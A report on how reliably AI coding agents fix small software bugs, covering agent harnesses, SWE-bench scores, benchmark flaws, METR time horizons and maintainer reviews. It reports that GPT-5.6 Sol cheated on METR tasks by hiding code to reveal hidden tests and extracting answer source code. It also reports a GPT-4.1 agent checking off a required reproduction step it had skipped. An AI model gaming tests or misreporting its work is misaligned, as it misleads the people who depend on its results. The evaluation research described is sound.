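# How well AI coding agents handle small software maintenance tasks

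## What coding agents do and what counts as a small task

Software maintenance is the work of fixing and improving an existing program after its first release. Much of it consists of small tasks, such as repairing a button that does nothing, finding out why a server has started returning errors, or simplifying code so tangled that developers avoid changing it. Software teams now give many of these tasks to AI coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges the task finished. How often agents succeed depends heavily on what counts as a small task and what counts as finished, and people in the field use both terms loosely.

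### From request to release

A program's source code is stored in a codebase, a collection of text files that can number in the thousands. A change starts with a request, often a written description of a bug. An engineer normally edits a private copy of the codebase, not the live program, and produces a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. The engineer then opens a pull request, which submits the patch to the project with a description so it can be checked and reviewed before anyone accepts it.

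Every proposed change first goes through continuous integration (CI), a set of automated builds, tests and style checks. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. Tests confirm that new code works and guard against regressions, where something that worked before a change no longer does. Then a person reads the patch and may send it back for changes. A maintainer, who has authority over what the project merges (accepts into its main code), makes the final decision.

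Merged code still has to reach the machines that serve users, and careful companies release it in stages. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes this process at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. After review, a second build and another run of the tests, a manager or technical lead signs off. The new version goes first to a site that only employees use, then to one that carries a little traffic from non-paying customers, then to three "canary" sites with paying customers among their users, and finally to the rest of the world. This can take days. Cloudflare's *Code Orange fail small complete* (2026) describes a similar process of releasing in "waves", which one of its systems went through more than 50 times in a week. If problems appear at an early stage, engineers can roll back to the previous version.

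Some maintenance begins at the far end of this route, with an alert, an automatic message that a running system is not working properly. It goes to the on-call engineer, the person responsible for answering alerts at that time. The engineer needs a diagnosis, which identifies the fault that caused the failure rather than a symptom such as "the site is slow".

### One small bug, step by step

A coding agent does the work between the request and the pull request. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness of OpenAI's Codex works. The harness sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files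 in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

*SWE-rebench* (2025), a paper that presents a large collection of bug-fixing tasks for agents, includes a simple worked example, which the researchers put in the agent's instructions to show it how to behave. The bug report concerns a script that should print the first ten prime numbers but doesn't. The agent copies the script into a file, runs it and gets 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, four of which are not prime. The agent has now reproduced the fault, so it will be able to tell when the fault is gone.

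The cause is a common off-by-one error. To decide whether a number is prime, the script tries to divide it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root, but Python's range leaves out the upper end. For 9, whose square root is 3, the script tries only 2, and for 4 it tries no divisors, so it counts both as prime. The agent edits one line to add 1 to the upper end, runs the script again, gets the correct list from 2 to 29 and submits.

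In real projects, an agent also has to find the relevant code and run the existing tests. *SWE-rebench* also prints a run by GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on scikit-rf, an open-source library for radio-frequency engineering. A user had reported that a plotting function checked `x` instead of `y` to guard against division by zero, and had written out the correction. The agent searched for the function's name and found it at line 4,830 of an 8,517-line file. It opened the file there, compared the code with the report and replaced two lines. It then searched the folders for tests, ran them all, saw no new failures and submitted. The harness then collected the edits into a patch and closed the session.

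The agent did not write a script that triggers the reported error, though its instructions told it to. They also told it to go through a checklist before submitting, and under the item on reproduction it wrote that this was a logic mistake, so it had reproduced the fault by inspecting the code. Skipping the script was probably harmless here, since the bug report contained the answer. But the agent had run no test before the edit, so the passing tests afterwards didn't show that the edit had fixed the fault, only that it had broken nothing they covered.

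Agents do not all take the steps in this order. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) observed that runs of *SWE-agent*, an early and influential harness, usually start by either trying to reproduce the fault or searching for the faulty lines. The harness also shapes how an agent works. SWE-agent showed the model at most 100 lines of a file at a time, suggested a narrower search when one returned more than 50 hits, and rejected edits that introduced syntax errors. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its agent, summarizes the loop as gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

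A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every file and command output uses some of it up. When a session nears the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. A two-line fix is unlikely to come near the limit, but a long job may reach it several times. Users can cap the number of turns or the money spent. Otherwise, the agent stops when it judges the task complete and, in the words of Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, "hands back something it believes works". The change still has to go through CI, review and release.

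### Five properties of a small task

Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a request to fix the failing tests in one file, where a single command shows whether the work is done. It also gives the example of "improve this codebase", a prompt with no natural end that can keep an agent running for a long time. "Small and well scoped" means something like the first request. But at least five properties of a task vary separately, so a task can be small in one respect and large in another.

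Patch size, in lines and files changed, is the easiest measure of a small task, so benchmark builders often rely on it. When *SWE-rebench* selects tasks for comparing models, it includes only those whose known solution changes at most three files and is no longer than 500 words. The next measure is the time a skilled person would need, including the time to find the fault. That time can be far out of proportion to the size of the patch. A single badly written firewall rule caused the Cloudflare outage that Graham-Cumming described, but even with every relevant team in the room or on the line, it took 70 minutes from the rule's release until the engineers were sure of the cause and had a fix.

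A third property is how much one must know beyond the changed code. Other programs may depend on that code in ways the file does not record, or the project may have unwritten conventions. The fourth is whether an automatic check can tell success from failure. For the prime-number script, a check can do this completely. Refactoring means changing how code is written or arranged without changing what it does. Tests can check whether the code still does the same thing, but not whether the new arrangement is better.

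The last property is how much harm a mistake could do, which depends on where the code runs and whether anyone can undo its effects. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can rewind a bad edit, but Anthropic notes that these checkpoints don't cover actions on databases or other remote systems.

A second Cloudflare outage shows how little we can infer about the other three properties from the first two. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare tells the rest of the internet to send traffic for those addresses to its network. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a cleanup job that engineers wrote to delete the prefixes customers wanted removed. The job requested the list from another program with the line `/v1/prefixes?pending_delete`, which includes a flag without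 a value. The other program treated the empty value as if the flag were absent and returned every prefix, and the job began deleting them all.

Hochstein (2026) points out in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that the receiving program needed something like `?pending_delete=true`. The cleanup job as a whole was a bigger piece of work, but correcting that line would add five characters, which an engineer who knew the answer could type in seconds. The line does badly on the remaining properties. Nobody could see the fault by reading the line alone, because the fault lay in how a different program handled an empty value. The automatic checks missed it because the tests followed the steps a customer would take and did not cover a job acting on its own, and the data in Cloudflare's staging environment were not realistic enough to expose it. Human reviewers also let it through.

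The network withdrew about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of those customers had brought, before an engineer stopped the job. Services that relied on them became unreachable. Engineers restored the last ones at 23:03. By the published timeline, that was a little over five hours after the job started, although the same post gives the incident's length as six hours and seven minutes. Tuber and Trumic do not mention an AI agent, and the line would have been just as dangerous whoever typed it.

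### Four standards of "done"

Cloudflare merged the cleanup job on February 5, fifteen days before it ran. Until then, it counted as finished by any test or review it had faced. Studies of coding agents also have difficulty judging when work is finished, and a success rate means little unless the reader knows which of four standards the study used.

The most common criterion for success is that the tests pass. Researchers usually grade with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see, and a computer can run them on thousands of patches without anyone reading the code. The weakness is that an automated check can accept a wrong or unacceptable patch, which is called a false pass.

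A stricter standard is that a maintainer would merge the patch. Maintainers also consider things that tests seldom check, such as whether the change fits the project's design or does more than anyone asked for. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the agent Devin, tries to measure this directly. It builds on criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for judging whether code is fit to merge, and a patch that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. The other way to apply the standard is to count real merges, but a maintainer can reject a sound patch because someone else has already fixed the problem.

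For alerts, the standard is whether the live system recovers in time. In the 2019 outage, Graham-Cumming and colleagues switched the firewall component off worldwide at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09, well before they had a corrected rule. This was a mitigation, an action that restores service, such as a rollback, whether or not anyone fixes the faulty code. An agent could meet this standard without writing a patch, and could miss it by taking an hour too long to write a perfect one.

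Last, the change should need no follow-up fix, which is a later pull request that corrects a fault introduced by a merged one. This takes the longest to measure. One contributor to the 2019 outage was a refactoring weeks earlier that mistakenly removed a protection against runaway processor use, which caused damage only once there was a bad rule. Even a long period without a reported fault is weak evidence, since it may mean only that nobody has yet used the code in the way that breaks it.

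### Why results need dates

According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the strongest models available in early December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. A high overall rank does not guarantee a high rank in programming. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their own benchmark but call it bad at software engineering.

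Much of the detailed evidence on maintenance work concerns older agents. For example, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 33,000 pull requests from Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The paper dates from January 2026, so all of those pull requests are older than the current models. The results look more recent than they are because the products have kept their names while the models inside them have changed. Claude Code, for instance, is a harness, and its user can switch the model it runs with one command.

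Models also change quickly. Fable 5.2 replaced version 5.1 on November 9, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Once most models solve most of a benchmark's tasks, their scores are too similar to distinguish them, which Cognition gives as one reason for building a new benchmark. The harness also affects the outcome, so Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* compares agents and their settings as well as models. A pass rate from 2025 therefore measures one model in one harness at one time. It may well be too low for a newer agent, but new measurements are needed to find out by how much.

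## Fixing a described bug: how often the tests pass

Most published success rates for bug fixing come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, or one of its successors. The tasks in SWE-bench are bugs that people have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a problem report on the code-hosting site GitHub) with the pull request that resolved it.

### How the tests grade a fix

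The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It submits a patch, which is checked against two sets of hidden tests (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is properly fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they catch regressions. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

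One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. According to the issue, Django's login function queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The project's own fix added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. A test for the bug might call the function without a username and count the queries, while a regression test might check that an ordinary user can still log in. The agent can fix the bug differently, as long as the tests pass.

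Benchmark operators have to stop the agent from looking up the answer. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history from the agent's copy, because that history contains the human fix. In February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness, test environments and token limits. When it reran key models, their scores improved significantly.

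SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. OpenAI had software developers check 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers on each, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. The developers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who already knew the code. They put about 39% of the 500 tasks under 15 minutes, 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, 8% between one and four hours, and fewer than 1% above that. By these estimates, about nine tenths of the tasks are small, taking an hour or less.

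### Scores in 2026

By June 2026, the best models were solving nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. R&D World (2026) collected these scores from the developers' own documents:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | none given | 58.6% |

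A score of 95% on 500 tasks means 25 failures. Even if all 25 were among the tasks of under an hour, Fable 5 would still have solved more than 94% of those. The overall score is much weaker evidence about the 45 or so longer tasks, since Fable 5 could have solved anywhere from fewer than half to all of them.

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor from the company Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Many of these tasks involve adding a new feature, so a Pro score doesn't measure bug fixing alone.

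Top scores are lower on newer benchmarks, but which model leads depends on the benchmark. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 21 points on SWE-bench Pro. On Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench, however, GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of tasks and Fable 5 solved 46.5%, according to *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026). The article's title refers to a stricter score that also counts taste and design, on which Fable 5 ranked first.

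DeepSWE, another newer benchmark, has longer tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 68% for GPT-6 Astra and 72% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own table, which Vellum reproduces, puts Astra ahead, with 74.1% to Sol's 72.7%. The version in OpenAI's table has only 113 tasks, so the standard error on each score is about four points, and neither result shows which model is better.

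All these results are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists coding among the areas that improved, so Fable 5.2 would probably match Fable 5's 95% on SWE-bench Verified. That score is so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly measure how much better Fable 5.2 is.

### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

Scores at the top of that scale are also the least trustworthy. By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3, one of its 2025 models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. In 59.4% of these tasks, the reviewers found faults serious enough to make the task extremely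 difficult or impossible.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so strict that it rejected working fixes. One such task concerns Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had reported that its diagram tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The project's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. That name wasn't in the user's report, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before any tests ran.

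In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, a pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues in one function, but the task description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones a model tended to fail. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Such a sample would seldom include tasks with the opposite fault, where the tests are so weak that wrong patches pass, because those tasks look solved.

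Fable 5 scored 95%, above the 84% that would be the maximum if those 82 tasks were impossible. It must therefore have passed at least 57 of them. One possible reason is that the answers were in the models' training data, since the projects and their fixes are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these, another Django task, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

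OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the human fix or details of the issue word for word. Given only the ID number of one task, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced the new pattern for checking usernames and the exact line numbers of the change.

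A model that can recite a fix when questioned did not necessarily use it in its graded run, and a better model may also be better at guessing what name a project would choose. But OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training. Scores were also much lower on SWE-rebench, which keeps adding recent issues. Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 57.6% of SWE-rebench tasks in December 2025, when the best models were scoring around 80% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that gap may be because the newer tasks are harder.

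OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and told other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, but it retracted that advice later in 2026. By then, the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, had found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and inspecting failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 tasks as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken.

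As before, some tests were too strict and some descriptions were incomplete. Other descriptions pointed toward the wrong behavior. This time OpenAI also found tests too weak to reject an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Memorization seems to matter less on Pro, since none of the models OpenAI questioned about its tasks could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

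The two kinds of faulty test skew pass rates in opposite directions. Strict tests make agents look worse than they are, because a patch that fails over a function name the tests didn't expect would usually have been fine in practice. Weak tests let incorrect patches pass, which makes agents look better than they are. Nobody has published a single correction that covers both, and even perfect tests would not show whether a maintainer would accept the patch.

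### One success and repeated success

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks and may not show how reliable an agent is on any one of them, so researchers use three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does, and pass^k is the chance that all k do.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent with a 90% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts 99.9% of the time, but in all three only 73% of the time.

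The same arithmetic applies to a batch of different tasks. Suppose a team gives an agent ten bugs and it has a 90% chance of fixing each one. On average it will fix nine, but the chance that it fixes all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To have a 90% chance of fixing all ten, it would need about a 99% chance of fixing each one.

Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks suit a model and others don't. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives an example from 2025 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gave GPT-5 programming tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. The result varied from run to run only on the remaining third.

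This affects how much retrying helps. If every attempt at every task were a coin flip, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time and six successes less than 2% of the time. With METR's split, treating only the tasks with varied results as coin flips, there would be at least one success about 66% of the time and six successes about 34% of the time. Retrying therefore helps with only some tasks, and only if someone can tell which attempt worked. A benchmark uses hidden tests to check this, but a team with a new bug may have no test that covers it.

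### Time horizons and tasks of under an hour

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, combines task length and reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Neither horizon measures how long the agent itself works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

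To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly p falls each time t doubles. The horizon is the value of t at which p falls to 50% or 80%.

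A model's 50% horizon can be much longer than its 80% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. A press article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have a horizon of about a human work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

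The curve also gives a rough success rate for small tasks. GPT-5's two horizons imply a slope (β) of about 0.56. The table applies that slope to all three models and treats a work week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The success rates are calculated from the curve, not measured.

| Model | 50% horizon | 15-minute task | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 86% | 66% |
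| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 h | 96% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) | about 40 h | 98% | 95% |

On the same assumptions, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be about seven hours. If the chance of completing each one-hour task is 95%, the chance of completing ten without a failure is about 60%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found some support for using one slope for every model. A shared slope predicted results better than separate ones on all but one of 12 measures. But the straight-line relationship does not hold for small tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as they get longer. A model that can handle 3-minute tasks is close to handling 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder. For the smallest maintenance jobs,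 the time a person would need is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

The horizons are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that anything above 16 hours was unreliable with its tasks at the time. In January, only 31 of those 228 tasks were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), though the November update added much longer ones. The human times are uncertain too, since METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that differences between human testers could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the doubling time barely changed. That much error matters less for a one-hour task, where it would move the 95% in the table to somewhere between 91% and 98%.

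Cheating is harder to correct for. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated these runs that there was no single clear result.

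Everyday work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, which are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's studies. METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. A bug that takes its regular maintainer 20 minutes might take such a person two hours, so the agent's chances of fixing it would be closer to those for a two-hour task.

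Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal work with estimates that extend METR's trend. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's argument concerns research work, which is more open-ended than fixing a described bug, so the gap may well be smaller for small fixes.

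METR does not publish a time horizon for 99% success, the rate an agent would need for a good chance of fixing ten bugs out of ten. To measure that horizon, METR would need many more very short tasks, and almost none of them could be faulty. If one task in a hundred had a broken test, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

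## Would maintainers merge a fix that passes the tests?

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would not merge agents' patches that pass the hidden tests. METR took patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and asked maintainers of the projects to review them.

### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a tool for running tests). Their three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Agents passed the tests about as often on these 95 as on the full set, so the sample is probably not unusually easy or hard. The tasks are small; the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

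The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already done with five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The oldest model dates from mid-2024 and the newest from the second half of 2025. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests.

The other 31 patches had failed the tests. METR used them to check its main analysis's assumption that maintainers would refuse every patch that fails the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one of them. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found overly strict tests far more often, but it looked at tasks that a model had repeatedly failed. METR's 31 patches weren't a random sample either. METR's results hardly changed when it corrected for the error rate it had found.

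To keep the reviews close to normal work, METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it stood before the fix. The maintainer either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR did not tell maintainers whether a person or an agent had written each patch, but they could sometimes have guessed, because the human patches are part of the projects' history and agents have recognizable habits. Maintainers saw several patches for the same issue, in separate rounds, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

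The reviews differed from real ones in a few ways. CI doesn't run on code that old, so the maintainers had no test or style reports and had to rely on METR's word that the patches passed tests. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any, and it removed the debugging files the agents left behind. Both decisions made the agents' patches look better than they would have in a real project.

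### The human baseline

Maintainers differ in their standards, and the same person may be stricter on some days than others. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, chosen at random. The projects had merged all 47, yet the maintainers in the study accepted only about 68% of them. On average they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they gave about 85% of them a rating of 80% or higher, so at least half of the human patches they rejected must have been close to acceptable.

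METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline. If the maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50%, meaning they accept its patches half as often as the human ones. The test results need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, a model with a raw rate of 34% could have an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty.

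### A gap of 24 points

Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR gives the rates themselves only in charts, but the two gaps are enough to work them out. The agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Among patches that passed the tests, maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the agents' and 68% of the humans'.

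The gap appeared in all three projects: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so pytest's larger gap could reflect either stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* presents the result as outright rejection. But the maintainers could only accept a patch or request changes, and in real projects a request for changes often leads to a second version that gets merged. METR therefore also tried a lower standard, counting every patch that a maintainer had rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable. This narrowed the unadjusted gap from 35 points to 24. About a third of the gap therefore came from patches that were nearly good enough, and the rest came from patches that needed more work.

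METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by tests and about 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. GPT-5's was 39 minutes and 2 minutes. These figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extend its curves beyond the data. They also aren't comparable with METR's better-known horizons, which come from other tasks. Still, they suggest that, by maintainers' standards, the best agents of 2025 failed more than half of 15-minute tasks.

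### Why maintainers sent patches back

The maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that didn't follow the project's standards. A more serious reason was that the patch broke other code. The most serious was that the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs of its own.

Tests aren't designed to catch poor style, but the maintainers also found patches that did not work, and The Decoder reports that this was the reason for many of the refusals. The hidden tests should have caught those patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* found the same weakness in SWE-bench Pro.

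Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its patches that passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but it produced working patches whose only problem was quality for many tasks on which 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality.

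GPT-5 produced 61 patches that passed the tests, about as many as Opus 4 (60) and Sonnet 4.5 (63), but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

The size of the gap is much more certain than whether it is growing. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not set a record on the benchmark, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for a growing gap weak.

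The study covers one benchmark and one harness, in the version Epoch AI used before its February 2026 upgrade. Its newest model, Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The 24-point gap can't simply be subtracted from the 95% that Claude Fable 5 scored on SWE-bench Verified in 2026, because the gap depends on the model's code quality as well as how strict maintainers are, and code quality was already improving between the models METR tested. METR adds that maintainers' standards may also change as agents write and review more of the code.

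### FrontierCode's blocking criteria

Evidence on newer models comes mostly from FrontierCode, a benchmark from the agent company Cognition. Maintainers decided in advance what they would require of a patch, and software checks each agent's patch against those requirements without a maintainer reading it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released on June 8, 2026, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

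The agent gets a short description of the task, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style. It is supposed to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. To meet the criteria, its patch has to solve the problem without breaking anything, pass the project's build and style checks, and include useful tests of its own. It also has to stay within the scope of the request and be readable to the people who will maintain it.

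Ordinary tests and commands check most of what can be verified mechanically, while a language model judges qualities such as readability. A language model can also adapt the hidden tests to the names an agent has chosen, which should prevent failures like the one in the Pylint task.

Each criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover faults that would make the maintainer refuse to merge, such as wrong behavior or, for some tasks, slow code or changes outside the agreed scope. Non-blockers cover things the maintainer would like but not insist on. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

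Suppose an agent tries one task five times. Two of its patches fail a blocker, and the other three clear all the blockers and meet 80%, 90% and 100% of the weighted criteria. Its pass rate is 60%, but its score is (0 + 0 + 80 + 90 + 100) / 5, or 54%. The score can never be higher than the pass rate. In a post of June 30, Cognition (2026) reported a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 on all 150 tasks, so the patches that passed earned about 93% of the available points on average.

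The pass rate is closer to a merge rate than the score is, but most published results are scores. Even the pass rate only predicts what maintainers would do, and the prediction depends on how well the grading criteria cover the ways a patch could be good or bad. To test the criteria, each task's author tried to get a passing grade with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy over SWE-bench Pro, but it is unclear what they measured, because they describe the improvement once as fewer false passes and once as fewer grading errors of every kind.

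Unlike METR's study, FrontierCode also can't isolate the gap between passing tests and being mergeable, because a zero may mean either that the patch doesn't work or that it works but the maintainer would still refuse it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks, but the benchmarks differ in both their tasks and their grading standard, and the scores don't show how much of the drop is due to each.

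### Results by difficulty

Cognition published the June results for all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Each set contains the next, so the last two columns of this table give approximate scores, calculated by subtraction, for the tasks that each smaller set leaves out.

| Model (June 2026, version 1.0) | All 150 | Hardest 100 | Hardest 50 | Middle 50 | Easiest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
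| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% | 34.3% | 13.4% | about 55% | about 87% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37% | 16% | 3.8% | about 28% | about 79% |

On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model.

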